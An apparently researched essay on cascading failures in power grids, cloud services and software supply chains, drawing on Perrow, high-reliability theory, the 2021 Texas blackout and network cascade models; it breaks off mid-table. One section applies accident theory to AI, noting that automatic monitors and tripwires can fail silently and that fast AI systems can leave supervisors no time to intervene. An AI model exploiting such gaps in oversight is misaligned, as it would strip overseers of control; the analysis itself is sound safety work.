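# Cascading failures in tightly coupled automated infrastructure

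## What a cascading failure is and which systems are prone to them

In a cascading failure, each part that fails causes other working parts to fail. When a power line trips, for example, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which can overload and trip too, until a whole region loses power. The same pattern occurs in computer networks, banking, factories and supply chains. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was a recent case. Engineers and sociologists have argued for forty years about why some systems stop a fault early while others pass it on, and in particular about how much depends on a system's design and how much on the people who run it.

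A common-cause failure, in which many parts fail from one shared cause without passing the failure to one another, can look like a cascade from outside. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a three-engined airliner whose mechanics fitted new oil plugs to every engine without the rubber seals. All three engines lost oil pressure in the same flight. No engine had damaged another, so better barriers between them would not have helped. Real incidents often combine the two kinds of failure, as when a bad software update disables half the machines at once and the other half then fail under the extra load.

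Coupling is the degree to which trouble in one part of a system spreads to the next, and a tightly coupled system has little buffer or delay between its parts. Slack is the spare capacity, stock or time that absorbs a disturbance. Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed part to a working one. A cloud service rents out computing over the internet. Its control plane is the software that configures and directs the service, while a separate part carries users' traffic. A fault in the control plane can therefore affect machines that have nothing wrong with them.

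### A worked example

Suppose ten identical servers evenly share a website's traffic of 850 requests a second. Each receives 85 and can handle 100. If one server fails, failover spreads its work over the other nine, which then receive about 94 each, and users notice nothing. If a second server fails, the remaining eight receive about 106 each, which is more than they can handle. When one of them crashes, the load rises to about 121 on each of the remaining seven, and the next crash raises it to about 142 on each of six. Soon all ten servers are down, two because of their own faults and eight because of overload.

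More generally, a group of N servers, each with capacity C and load L, can lose k servers as long as NL/(N − k) ≤ C, or equivalently k ≤ N(1 − L/C). With these figures the limit is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, so the group can survive the loss of one server but not two.

Failover worked as intended both times, but it also spread the failure. Either of two modest measures, arranged beforehand, would have prevented this. Twelve servers sharing the same 850 requests would carry 71 each and survive three losses. Alternatively, the last eight servers could refuse 50 of the 850 requests, about 6 per cent, and keep running at 100 each, which is called load shedding. Real servers also slow down before they crash, and impatient users click again, which adds load at the worst moment. Spare capacity doesn't protect against a common cause, such as a faulty update installed on all ten servers, which would stop them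 all whether they were carrying 85 requests each or 5.

### Normal accident theory

The arithmetic is easy when an engineer knows every path a failure can take, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow was interested in systems where nobody knows them all. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of a study of the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which he had first described in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

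A faulty check valve let water into equipment that cleans the plant's feedwater, which probably started the accident. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit stuck open and let coolant escape. The control panel showed the valve as closed because its indicator registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Someone had also closed two other valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. Pressure was falling in the reactor core while it rose in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. The operators had learned in training to fear a pressurizer filled solid with water, so they cut the emergency cooling back to about half. This was a mistake, but experts at the reactor's manufacturer had been debating for months whether it might be the correct response. So many alarms were sounding that the operators switched some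 off. At one point the computer's printout of events ran an hour and a half behind.

In 1981 Perrow believed that the core was only damaged. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he reports that more than half of it melted, and that all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident. He counts four failures at the plant, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any one of the four on its own.

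Perrow used this case and others to classify systems along two axes. The first runs from linear to complex interactions. An assembly line is linear, so a breakdown in the middle stops the line and everyone can see why. A chemical plant that reuses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, because trouble can appear somewhere that seems unrelated. The second axis runs from loose to tight coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a teacher falls ill, the department can find another or move the class. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other manufacturers' designs.

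Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are an inescapable property of the system, though they might be very rare. He concluded that society should abandon some of these systems, shrink others, and redesign the rest to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

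Perrow's argument about who should control a system matters for automated infrastructure. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both at once. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the same trade-off in system design, where centralising makes a system less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralising does the reverse.

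He also distrusts added safety devices. A backup is one more component that can fail in its own ways and affect the rest of the system. Dulac and colleagues recount how, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups also change how people behave. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because its booster joints had a second O-ring behind the first, but the failure of the first caused the second to fail too.

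### Placing a system on the axes

The questions below are based on the traits Perrow lists for each end of each axis. The first four concern interactions and the last three concern coupling. The answers describe large power grids and large cloud services in general, and a particular system may differ.

| Question | Power grid | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Can one fault hit parts that look unrelated? | Yes, through weather, control software or identical protection settings | Yes, through shared login, naming and configuration services |
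| Do outputs feed back as inputs? | Yes: automatic controllers respond to voltages that other controllers have just changed | Yes: repeated requests, automatic scaling and load balancing |
| Do operators see the system's state, or infer it? | Mostly infer it, from remote readings and a computed model | Infer it, from dashboards that may depend on the failing service |
| Does anyone understand the whole? | The physics, largely; every controller's behaviour, no | No, and the software changes constantly |
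| Can the process wait? | No: supply has to match demand from second to second | Partly: a backup job can queue for hours, a login cannot |
| Is there another way to do the job? | Other lines and power stations, within their limits | Often another region or a stored copy |
| Does slack turn up by luck, or only where someone built it in? | Only where planners arranged reserves | Mostly where someone paid for it |

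A power grid is among the most tightly coupled systems people have built. Its interactions are less complex than a cloud service's because the physics of current is well understood, though each added automatic controller makes them more complex. A cloud service's interactions are already highly complex, and its coupling is harder to state because the designers choose it. Regions are loosely coupled if they share nothing, but tightly coupled if a single control plane can send one configuration to all of them within seconds, even when their data centres are far apart.

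### The case for high reliability

If Perrow is right, an organisation that runs a complex, tightly coupled technology can postpone an accident but not prevent one. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them, Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork in three of these organisations: the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's electricity grid, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three aimed for no failures and came far closer to that goal than should have been possible under organisation theory.

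The carriers are the most striking case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts point out that the crews are young and largely inexperienced, and that half the officers leave each year. A ship has to rebuild its working organisation roughly every eighteen months, yet it performs very well. Stable teams with long experience might explain a good record in air traffic control, but on the carriers the explanation has to lie in something the crew does.

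The Berkeley researchers' findings bear on Perrow's dilemma about control. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. Authority is centralised in routine work and moves to whoever is closest when there is no time to ask. At least three people help set the gear that catches each aircraft. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) describes the underlying habits as "collective mindfulness". People in such organisations dwell on small failures and distrust simple explanations. They keep watching the actual work, prepare to recover from failures as well as prevent them, and let the most experienced person decide. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, a record that anyone who calls accidents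 inevitable needs to explain.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the organisation had every reason to be careful and had never had an accidental detonation. Sagan nevertheless concluded that Perrow's theory explained the incidents better. According to Perrow's summary, Sagan found ineffective training, accidents from which nobody learned, and lessons that made matters worse, because the units involved were protecting their own interests. Sagan also developed the point about backups, arguing that redundancy may do more harm than good.

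*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that this does not settle the question, because the same near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of defences that held. That is a fair objection to relying on the number of incidents. Sagan's evidence about learning is harder to explain away, because high reliability theorists expect a careful organisation to learn from its close calls, and the one he studied often did not, despite having a very strong motive to do so.

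### Objections to both theories

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, criticizes Perrow's theory in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use for policy. He also argues that attempts to expand it with ideas about power and group interests really replace it.

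The complaint about definitions matters most to anyone filling in a table like the one above. Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's chart with the accident record and find mismatches. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, yet commercial flying has a remarkably low accident rate. He put most manufacturing in the safest corner, but oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing, have high accident rates. Mining is low on the chart, though it has always been deadly. Perrow saw part of this problem himself, and admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex and how coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it failed, which would make the argument circular.

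Perrow argues that complexity and coupling can be measured with effort, citing a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that did so for petrochemical plants and, by his account, supported the theory. He also argues that a mine's death toll doesn't count against him, since he was predicting only system accidents. The second reply is sound, but it concedes Hopkins's point that the theory covers few accidents.

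Perrow also concedes that the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. He holds that preventable failures of single components are vastly more common than system accidents. He blames their persistence on production pressure, on investigators with an interest in blaming operators, and on companies that can push the cost of accidents onto the public.

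Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questions whether even Three Mile Island, the founding case, belongs in the category. Perrow's own account contains evidence for this doubt. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake with the cooling. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants, but departments passed it around until after Three Mile Island. That looks like an ordinary management failure. Perrow answers that the warning stands out only in hindsight, because American plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year and nobody could have told in advance which one mattered. When the manufacturer did send out new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months. Both readings fit the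 facts, so an assessor probably has to plan for known faults that go unfixed as well as combinations of failures that nobody foresaw.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticizes Perrow on different grounds. She argues that he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, and then shows that redundancy adds complexity. But engineers can also remove the hazard, simplify the design or decouple its parts, and these measures usually cost less. They can also limit the damage from a failure without foreseeing its cause, as a ship's designer does by providing lifeboats. She and her co-authors also object to classifying whole industries by complexity and coupling, because both depend on the particular design and can differ widely between two nuclear plants or two cloud services.

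An accident can also happen when nothing breaks. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent in 1999, the movement produced a brief false signal, as the engineers had expected. The software registered the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had worked. This is a troubling example for automated infrastructure because checking or duplicating each component would have found nothing wrong.

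The high reliability school's argument is also weak. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can also delay or divert a landing. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good safety records support Perrow. However, the Berkeley sample also included a power grid, which is hard to call loosely coupled. La Porte and Consolini described their organisations as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and stable technical processes. A cloud provider that changes its software every day has neither, so it has no strong reason to expect that copying the carriers' habits will produce the same results.

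Perrow later concluded that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. At the turn of 2000, many computers mishandled the new date despite years of repairs. Cash machines, credit card systems and power plants had faults, but the faults did not spread. He took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had supposed. How far that still holds depends on how many separate systems have since come to rely on the same few services.

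### Applying the theory to AI

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, made the first detailed case that AI systems fit Perrow's description. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) gives four reasons. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so operators may be unable to recognize near misses and learn from them. The systems act quickly, which can leave a human supervisor no time to step in. Their developers have goals other than safety, including deadlines and secrecy. Finally, rivalry rewards speed over testing, especially in war and trading. Maas also applies Perrow's warning about safety devices to automatic monitors and tripwires, which are additional parts that can fail silently or lead users to trust them too much.

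Maas also says the danger is smaller when an algorithm's output has to pass through a slow human institution, such as a court, because the delay gives people a chance to catch errors. He recommends using varied AI designs so that one flaw does not make all the systems fail at once, though this addresses common-cause failures more than cascades.

Alan Chan's 2021 workshop paper *Loss of control* again applied Perrow's framework to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), one of Chan's points is that models perform poorly on data unlike their training data, with unwanted consequences once people use them in the real world. Bianchi and colleagues build on Maas and Chan by adding two properties to Perrow's two. The first is availability. Anyone can download a model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so the possible points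 of failure are all over the world. The second is incompleteness, since developers release models that are accurate only up to a certain level. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked 80 per cent of the time.

They classed the AI of that time as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, and expected later systems to become both complex and tightly coupled, which is the dangerous combination. Developers have since connected language models to tools, to live services and to each other, so that part of the forecast has come true. Their suggested remedy of deliberately adding slack is still a good one. For example, a car can show a confirmation screen before it acts on a spoken command.

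These arguments all rest on analogy, and none of these authors measured coupling or counted accidents. Perrow's categories have also long been hard to apply. Bianchi and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow himself had ruled it out as an example. More recent work leans towards Leveson's systems safety approach. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to AI and argues that developers routinely confuse making a model work better with making the whole system safe, which leaves front-line programmers and customers responsible. For a grid or a cloud service, applying this approach means examining what the model can switch off, how fast it can do so, and what else depends on it, none of which an accuracy score measures.

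## Mapping dependencies, including the hidden ones

To judge how far a failure could spread, an assessor needs a map of dependencies, with an arrow from each part to everything that relies on it. Most maps start from the classification in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which divides the links between infrastructures into four types.

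A physical dependency is a need for something material. A coal-fired power station needs trains to bring its coal, and the railway may need the station's electricity. A cyber dependency is a need for information, as when a grid's operators rely on computers to read and adjust distant equipment. A geographic dependency exists when one local event can damage several things. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang under the same bridge. Neither needs the other, but damage to the bridge could cut both. An assessor who traced only inputs and outputs would miss this risk of a common-cause failure.

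Logical dependencies are all the remaining types, and most of them involve human decisions. Cheap petrol, for instance, leads more people to drive on holiday, which congests the roads. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) of Argonne National Laboratory complained that assessors rarely include this type and tend to file it under "human factors". Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, still found little work on how to apply or quantify it. This gap is serious because the contracts and rules that determine who loses power first are logical dependencies.

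### Building the map

The assessor starts with a service that has to continue, such as a hospital's intensive care unit, and lists what it needs. For each item, the assessor records the supplier, the physical connection, how long the unit can manage without it and what takes over if it fails. Backups are assessed in the same way because they have dependencies too. A generator with three days of diesel, for example, replaces a dependency on the grid with a dependency on fuel deliveries. If the hospital's fuel company also has priority contracts with the waterworks and the telephone exchange, all three backup plans can fail together on the fourth day. The assessor then asks each supplier the same questions, and looks for parts that many others rely on and for loops, where suppliers depend on each other.

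No organisation finishes mapping its dependencies. If every organisation had twenty suppliers and none overlapped, the third level of the map would have 8,000 entries. Petit and Lewis reported that the tools under development in 2016 covered only first-order effects, meaning the direct consequences of losing one asset, and that most did not work with one another. The important dependency is often less direct. When the Galaxy 4 communications satellite failed in 1998, most American pagers stopped working, including those of doctors who had probably never considered how their pages were delivered.

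Some shared inputs are easy to miss because nobody pays for them. *6G Resilience* (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) points out that mobile networks, banks and power grids all take precise time from navigation satellites such as GPS. The signals are weak when they reach the ground, and cheap devices can jam them. A drift of milliseconds can disrupt financial trading, and timing errors in a grid's measurements can contribute to instability. A company can have separate suppliers for every input it has listed and still depend on satellite timing.

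Cable routes can also be a hidden dependency. Connections bought from two telecoms companies may run through the same duct, since carriers lease fibre from each other. In July 2001 a freight train caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore and burned cables belonging to several internet carriers.

Circular dependencies are hard to see because different people map each half. Mobile networks need power from the grid, and the grid increasingly needs communications for monitoring and control, but engineers on each side may assume the other service will always be available. Owners also keep their data private, both for commercial reasons and because a complete map would help an attacker. According to *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*, a news story republished by the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation, University of Texas researchers studying the 2021 blackout could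 not get data on critical electricity customers, even though the grid operator supported their inquiry.

### Texas, February 2021

That blackout began when an arctic front froze equipment at power stations and gas wells. ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, ran short of generation in the early hours of 15 February and ordered local utilities to start cutting customers' power. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that operators at one point had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 megawatts of generators from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. They succeeded, but the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least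 210 died.

Some of the customers who lost power were gas producers. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many Texan power stations burn their gas, so each power cut risked reducing the fuel supply, shutting down more generators and requiring further cuts. ERCOT had not anticipated this loop. It decides how much demand to shed, and the utilities choose which circuits to switch off. Utilities keep a list of critical customers, such as hospitals, that they try not to disconnect, but most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on it.

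Before the storm, Oncor, the utility based in Dallas, knew of 35 critical gas facilities on its network. It later counted 795. AEP Texas's count rose from 11 to 171, and Texas-New Mexico Power's from 2 to 177. Together, the three utilities had known of 48 of the 1,143 sites, about 4 per cent.

Gas sites were left unprotected from power cuts partly because of paperwork problems and agreements that an engineer would not have found by tracing pipes and wires. Customers had to apply for protection, and The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021) reported that some gas companies had not filled in the form and others did not know it existed. The president of the Texas Oil and Gas Association objected that the form's wording excluded "field services", which many companies could reasonably have read as including their wells. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant who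 studied the blackout for five former state regulators, also found that some gas companies had volunteered critical sites for disconnection in an emergency in return for cheaper electricity.

The loop made the disaster worse but didn't start it. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58 per cent of the fall in gas production. Loss of power caused between 21.5 and 23.5 per cent (FERC and NERC give both figures), partly because the storm had brought down power lines. Of the gas-fired generating units that ran short of fuel, 60 per cent had failed or cut their output before load shedding began. The clearest evidence of the loop is at the gas processing plants, where the share of losses due to power cuts rose from 15 per cent on 14 February, before the load shedding, to 21 per cent on 17 February. Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2026), in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*,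 also conclude that no single problem explains the disaster, though they count the failure to identify risks along the fuel supply chain as a major contributor.

Texas then passed a law requiring a map of its electricity supply chain. The Texas Electricity Supply Chain Security and Mapping Committee (2025) describes the map, which first appeared in April 2022 and which officials update twice a year. It covers power lines, gas wells, pipelines and processing plants, and since 2023 also roads and waterworks. The committee still has trouble obtaining data on the local distribution lines that feed the gas sites, the links that mattered in 2021, and must request it from each utility. A utility that signs a confidentiality agreement may see only the critical gas facilities in its own area.

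Better information also created a new problem, because so many gas facilities registered as critical that utilities feared they would have too few circuits left to rotate the outages fairly. State officials responded with guidance that ranks the facilities, with pipelines that feed power stations in the top group and the smallest wells at the bottom. *Critical Infrastructure Activities at the Railroad Commission*, an August 2025 report by the Texas State Auditor's Office, found that the commission, which regulates gas in Texas, still needed to make sure it received emergency plans from every gas operator on the map.

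FERC and NERC reported better preparation and coordination across the American grid during the severe cold of winter 2026. However, *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026) described the system as running "very close to the edge" during that winter's Storm Fern. A gas industry report, covered in *Electric sector needs firm gas supply to protect grid reliability* (Wilden, 2026), called for still closer coordination between the gas and electric industries.

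### Software dependency chains

Software has the opposite problem from Texas gas, because much of its dependency map is public but too large for anyone to read, and it changes every hour. Programmers build most applications from packages, which are bundles of reusable code that others publish in online registries such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. A package the programmer chooses is a direct dependency. The packages it needs, and the ones those need in turn, are transitive dependencies. An installation tool fetches them all automatically, so the programmer may never have heard of the transitive ones.

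*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and the 39 people who maintained them. Some popular packages could each affect more than 100,000 others. 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, so a stolen password from one of them could do more harm than most software bugs.

Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some work almost alone. In *Census III of Free and Open Source Software*, Nagle, Powell and colleagues (2024) looked at who writes the most widely used projects outside npm. In 17 per cent of the projects, one developer had made more than 80 per cent of the year's changes, and in 40 per cent, one or two developers had.

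A chain of dependencies can fail when someone removes one of them. In March 2016 a developer in a dispute over a package's name withdrew more than 250 of his packages from npm. One of them, left-pad, was eleven lines of code that added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Large programming tools relied on it through several intermediate packages, so developers around the world could not build their software. Websites already running had their own copies and kept working. npm restored left-pad in about two and a half hours and later restricted withdrawals.

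Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a Java package that records what a program does. An attacker who got a vulnerable program to record a certain line of text could make it download and run hostile code. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, Wetter and Ringland (2021) first counted more than 35,000 affected packages, about 8 per cent of the Java package repository Maven Central. Google, where both worked, reduced this to about 17,000 once it was clear that only one of Log4j's two main components had the flaw. In the first count, more than 80 per cent of the affected packages depended on Log4j through at least one other package, often through a chain of five steps. Long chains slow repair because each package may have to release a new version before the next one can.

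The 2024 attack on xz, a compression package, exploited its reliance on essentially one maintainer, who was tired and unpaid. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and hid a backdoor in two of them. The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but some versions of Linux had modified it to work with another component that loaded xz. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by luck rather than through an inventory or audit. In March 2024 he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and he investigated. By then, the bad versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux.

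Attackers have since targeted the registries on a larger scale. On 8 September 2025, one tricked a maintainer with a fake npm email and put code for stealing cryptocurrency into 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The bad versions were available for about two hours, and the attacker earned very little. A self-copying program called Shai-Hulud appeared a week later. It stole developers' credentials and used them to infect their packages. Its spread was a cascading failure in the strict sense, because each infected developer could infect others. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported over 500 compromised packages. A second version in November infected nearly 800 and exposed stolen secrets in more than 25,000 online code repositories.

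In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The developers of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to language models, ran Trivy as part of their release process. They believe the compromised scanner gave the attackers the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. At the end of that month, attackers took over a maintainer's account for axios, a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week. They added a dependency that carried malware and left axios's own code almost untouched. The malicious versions were available for about three hours.

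Download figures like these indicate how many machines an attack could reach, but they count the same machine many times. Actual damage depends on who installs the compromised version in the few hours before someone removes it.

### Methods for finding hidden dependencies

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions and suppliers, and the links between them. A presidential order in May 2021 pushed companies that sell software to the US government to provide one. In a case like Log4Shell, a company with good SBOMs can search them for Log4j instead of searching every machine. SBOMs would not have helped against the xz backdoor before Freund discovered it, because they would have correctly listed a package that everyone trusted. An SBOM also leaves out most of what a running service needs from outside, such as login systems, satellite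 timing and cables.

Evidence suggests that these lists are often inaccurate. There is weaker evidence on whether they limit damage. Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects for *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024). The tools often produced different lists for the same project and left out dependencies. An assessor should probably generate the list with two tools and investigate any differences.

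Engineers can also look for dependencies by deliberately switching something off and watching what else stops. Netflix popularized this method with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to respond. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the cloud machines that Netflix rented. Of more than 2,700 Netflix database servers, 218 were restarted, and 22 of those did not come back. Automatic systems replaced them, and Netflix reported no downtime. The result is encouraging, but the account is Netflix's own, and nobody knows how its systems would have done without the earlier testing.

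A deliberate test can reveal loops and forgotten backups that are missing from the documentation, but it covers only failures that someone has thought of and is willing to cause. A cloud company can shut down a server as a test, but a grid operator can't cut power to gas wells in a hard frost to see what happens. The 2021 Texas law requires at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter. A drill can show whether staff know the procedure and have the right lists, but not how much gas would stop flowing.

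Incident records cover failures that nobody would dare to cause, and sometimes ones that nobody imagined. They omit failures that have not yet happened, and they help only if someone acts on them. The Texas loop had been on record for a decade before the 2021 blackout. FERC's *Outages and Curtailments* (2011) described how rolling blackouts during a cold spell that February added to the troubles of gas producers in Texas and New Mexico. It advised grid companies to locate critical gas facilities and find out whether they could protect them. It also noted that ERCOT had a very similar event in 1989 and that nobody had used the lessons to prevent the 2011 outages. After the 2021 blackout, Oncor's vice president for regulatory affairs said that not every gas company completed the form, and that there was "simply no compulsion for them" to do so.

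## Modelling how failures spread between networks

To work out how far a failure would spread, an assessor needs a dependency map, which shows what each part depends on, and a rule for when a part fails. Most of the theory uses one of three rules. In a threshold cascade, a part fails when enough of its neighbours have failed. Under load redistribution, it fails when the work it takes over from others exceeds its capacity. In interdependent networks, it fails when it loses either its partner in another network or its connection to the main body of its own network. The choice of rule can reverse an assessor's conclusion about whether it is dangerous to join two networks.

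All three treat a system as a set of nodes, such as power stations or servers, joined by links. A node's degree is the number of links it has.

### Threshold cascades

A system can absorb thousands of small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) offers an explanation. In the model, each node has a threshold between 0 and 1 and fails once at least that fraction of its neighbours has failed. If the threshold is 0.18, a node with four neighbours fails as soon as one of them does (25 per cent), but a node with ten neighbours fails only when two do (20 per cent).

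Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. With a threshold of 0.18, that means any node with one to five neighbours. A small failure can grow into a very large one only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. On a random network this happens when

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

where pₖ is the share of nodes with degree k, ρₖ is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average degree.

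In this model, extra links give a failure more routes to spread, but they also make each node less likely to fail when one neighbour does, because that neighbour is a smaller share of the total. Large cascades therefore occur only within a limited range of average degree, from about one to about six for a threshold of 0.18. Cascades of all sizes occur near the lower end of this range, while almost every shock near the upper end dies out at once. In one set of 1,000 trials near the upper end, a single shock brought down the entire network and none of the others spread far.

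An operator of such a system would see a long record of contained faults and reasonably conclude that it was stable, which is another reason to be careful about treating a good record as proof of high reliability. Watts designed the rule mainly for people who copy one another's decisions, and applied it to infrastructure by analogy. The rule suits a part that needs a certain share of the parts it depends on to be working, such as a database that stops when too many of its copies are unreachable. It does not account for load that moves from failed parts to working ones.

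### Load redistribution

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, put the load in. In their model every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load L is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α measures the spare capacity. The ten web servers of the earlier example, each carrying 85 requests with room for 100, had an α of about 0.18. The modeller removes one node, lets the traffic find new shortest paths, removes every node that is now over capacity, and repeats until nothing is overloaded.

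In Motter and Lai's model, the size of a cascade depends on how unevenly load is spread across the network. They built networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs had very many links. With 20 per cent spare capacity at every node, removing the busiest node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with 100 per cent spare capacity, the largest connected group shrank by more than a fifth. Removing a node at random usually did little, because most nodes carry little traffic. In a network where every node had exactly three links, no cascade followed even when spare capacity was only 5 per cent.

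They then ran the model on maps of two real networks. In the internet of 2000, which was mapped as 6,474 smaller networks, removing one well-chosen node could disconnect more than 20 per cent of the rest when spare capacity was 40 per cent or less. In the western US power grid, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half the grid connected, even with 100 per cent spare capacity.

The overloads can occur far from the original fault. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example from the same model in which the loss of one link overloads distant ones. An assessor who checks only the neighbours of a failed part could miss these overloads.

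### Interdependent networks

The blackout that covered the whole of Italy on 28 September 2003 became the standard example for a theory of interdependent networks. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a failure of transmission lines that shut down generation and then disabled parts of the communications network, which hindered the grid's recovery.

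*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the theory on a map of Italy. One power station fails and four servers lose their supply. Three more servers lose contact with the rest of the communications network. The power stations that those servers control shut down, other stations lose their connection to the grid, and the process continues until more than half the system has failed. This sequence comes from a model, not from records of Italy's 2003 blackout, and the model assumes that each server depended on the nearest power station. The blackout motivated the theory but didn't test it.

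The model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature* in 2010. The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes and with links placed at random. Each node in A has one partner in B, and neither can work without the other. To work, a node must also belong to the largest connected group in its own network, here called the core. The modeller removes nodes from A at random, leaving a share p, and then removes the lost nodes' partners from B. Some of the remaining nodes in B are now cut off from B's core, so they fail, and their partners in A fail too. These failures break up A further, and the damage passes back and forth until it stops or no working nodes are left.

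Let k be the average degree in each network and P the share of all nodes that end up in the working core. For one network alone,

P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]

The bracket is the probability that a node has at least one link to the core. For the coupled pair, a node and its partner both need such a link, each in its own network, so the probability is squared:

P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]²

If k = 4, a single network breaks up when random failures leave fewer than 1/k of its nodes, or 25 per cent. The coupled pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k, or about 61 per cent. Just above that threshold, the core still contains 31 per cent of all nodes, and just below it there is no core. A single network with the same initial damage would keep about 54 per cent of its nodes connected.

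Solving each equation for p shows why the drop is sudden. The solution gives the share of nodes that must survive the initial damage for a core of a given size to stay connected.

| Size of the core | Survivors needed, one network | Survivors needed, coupled pair |
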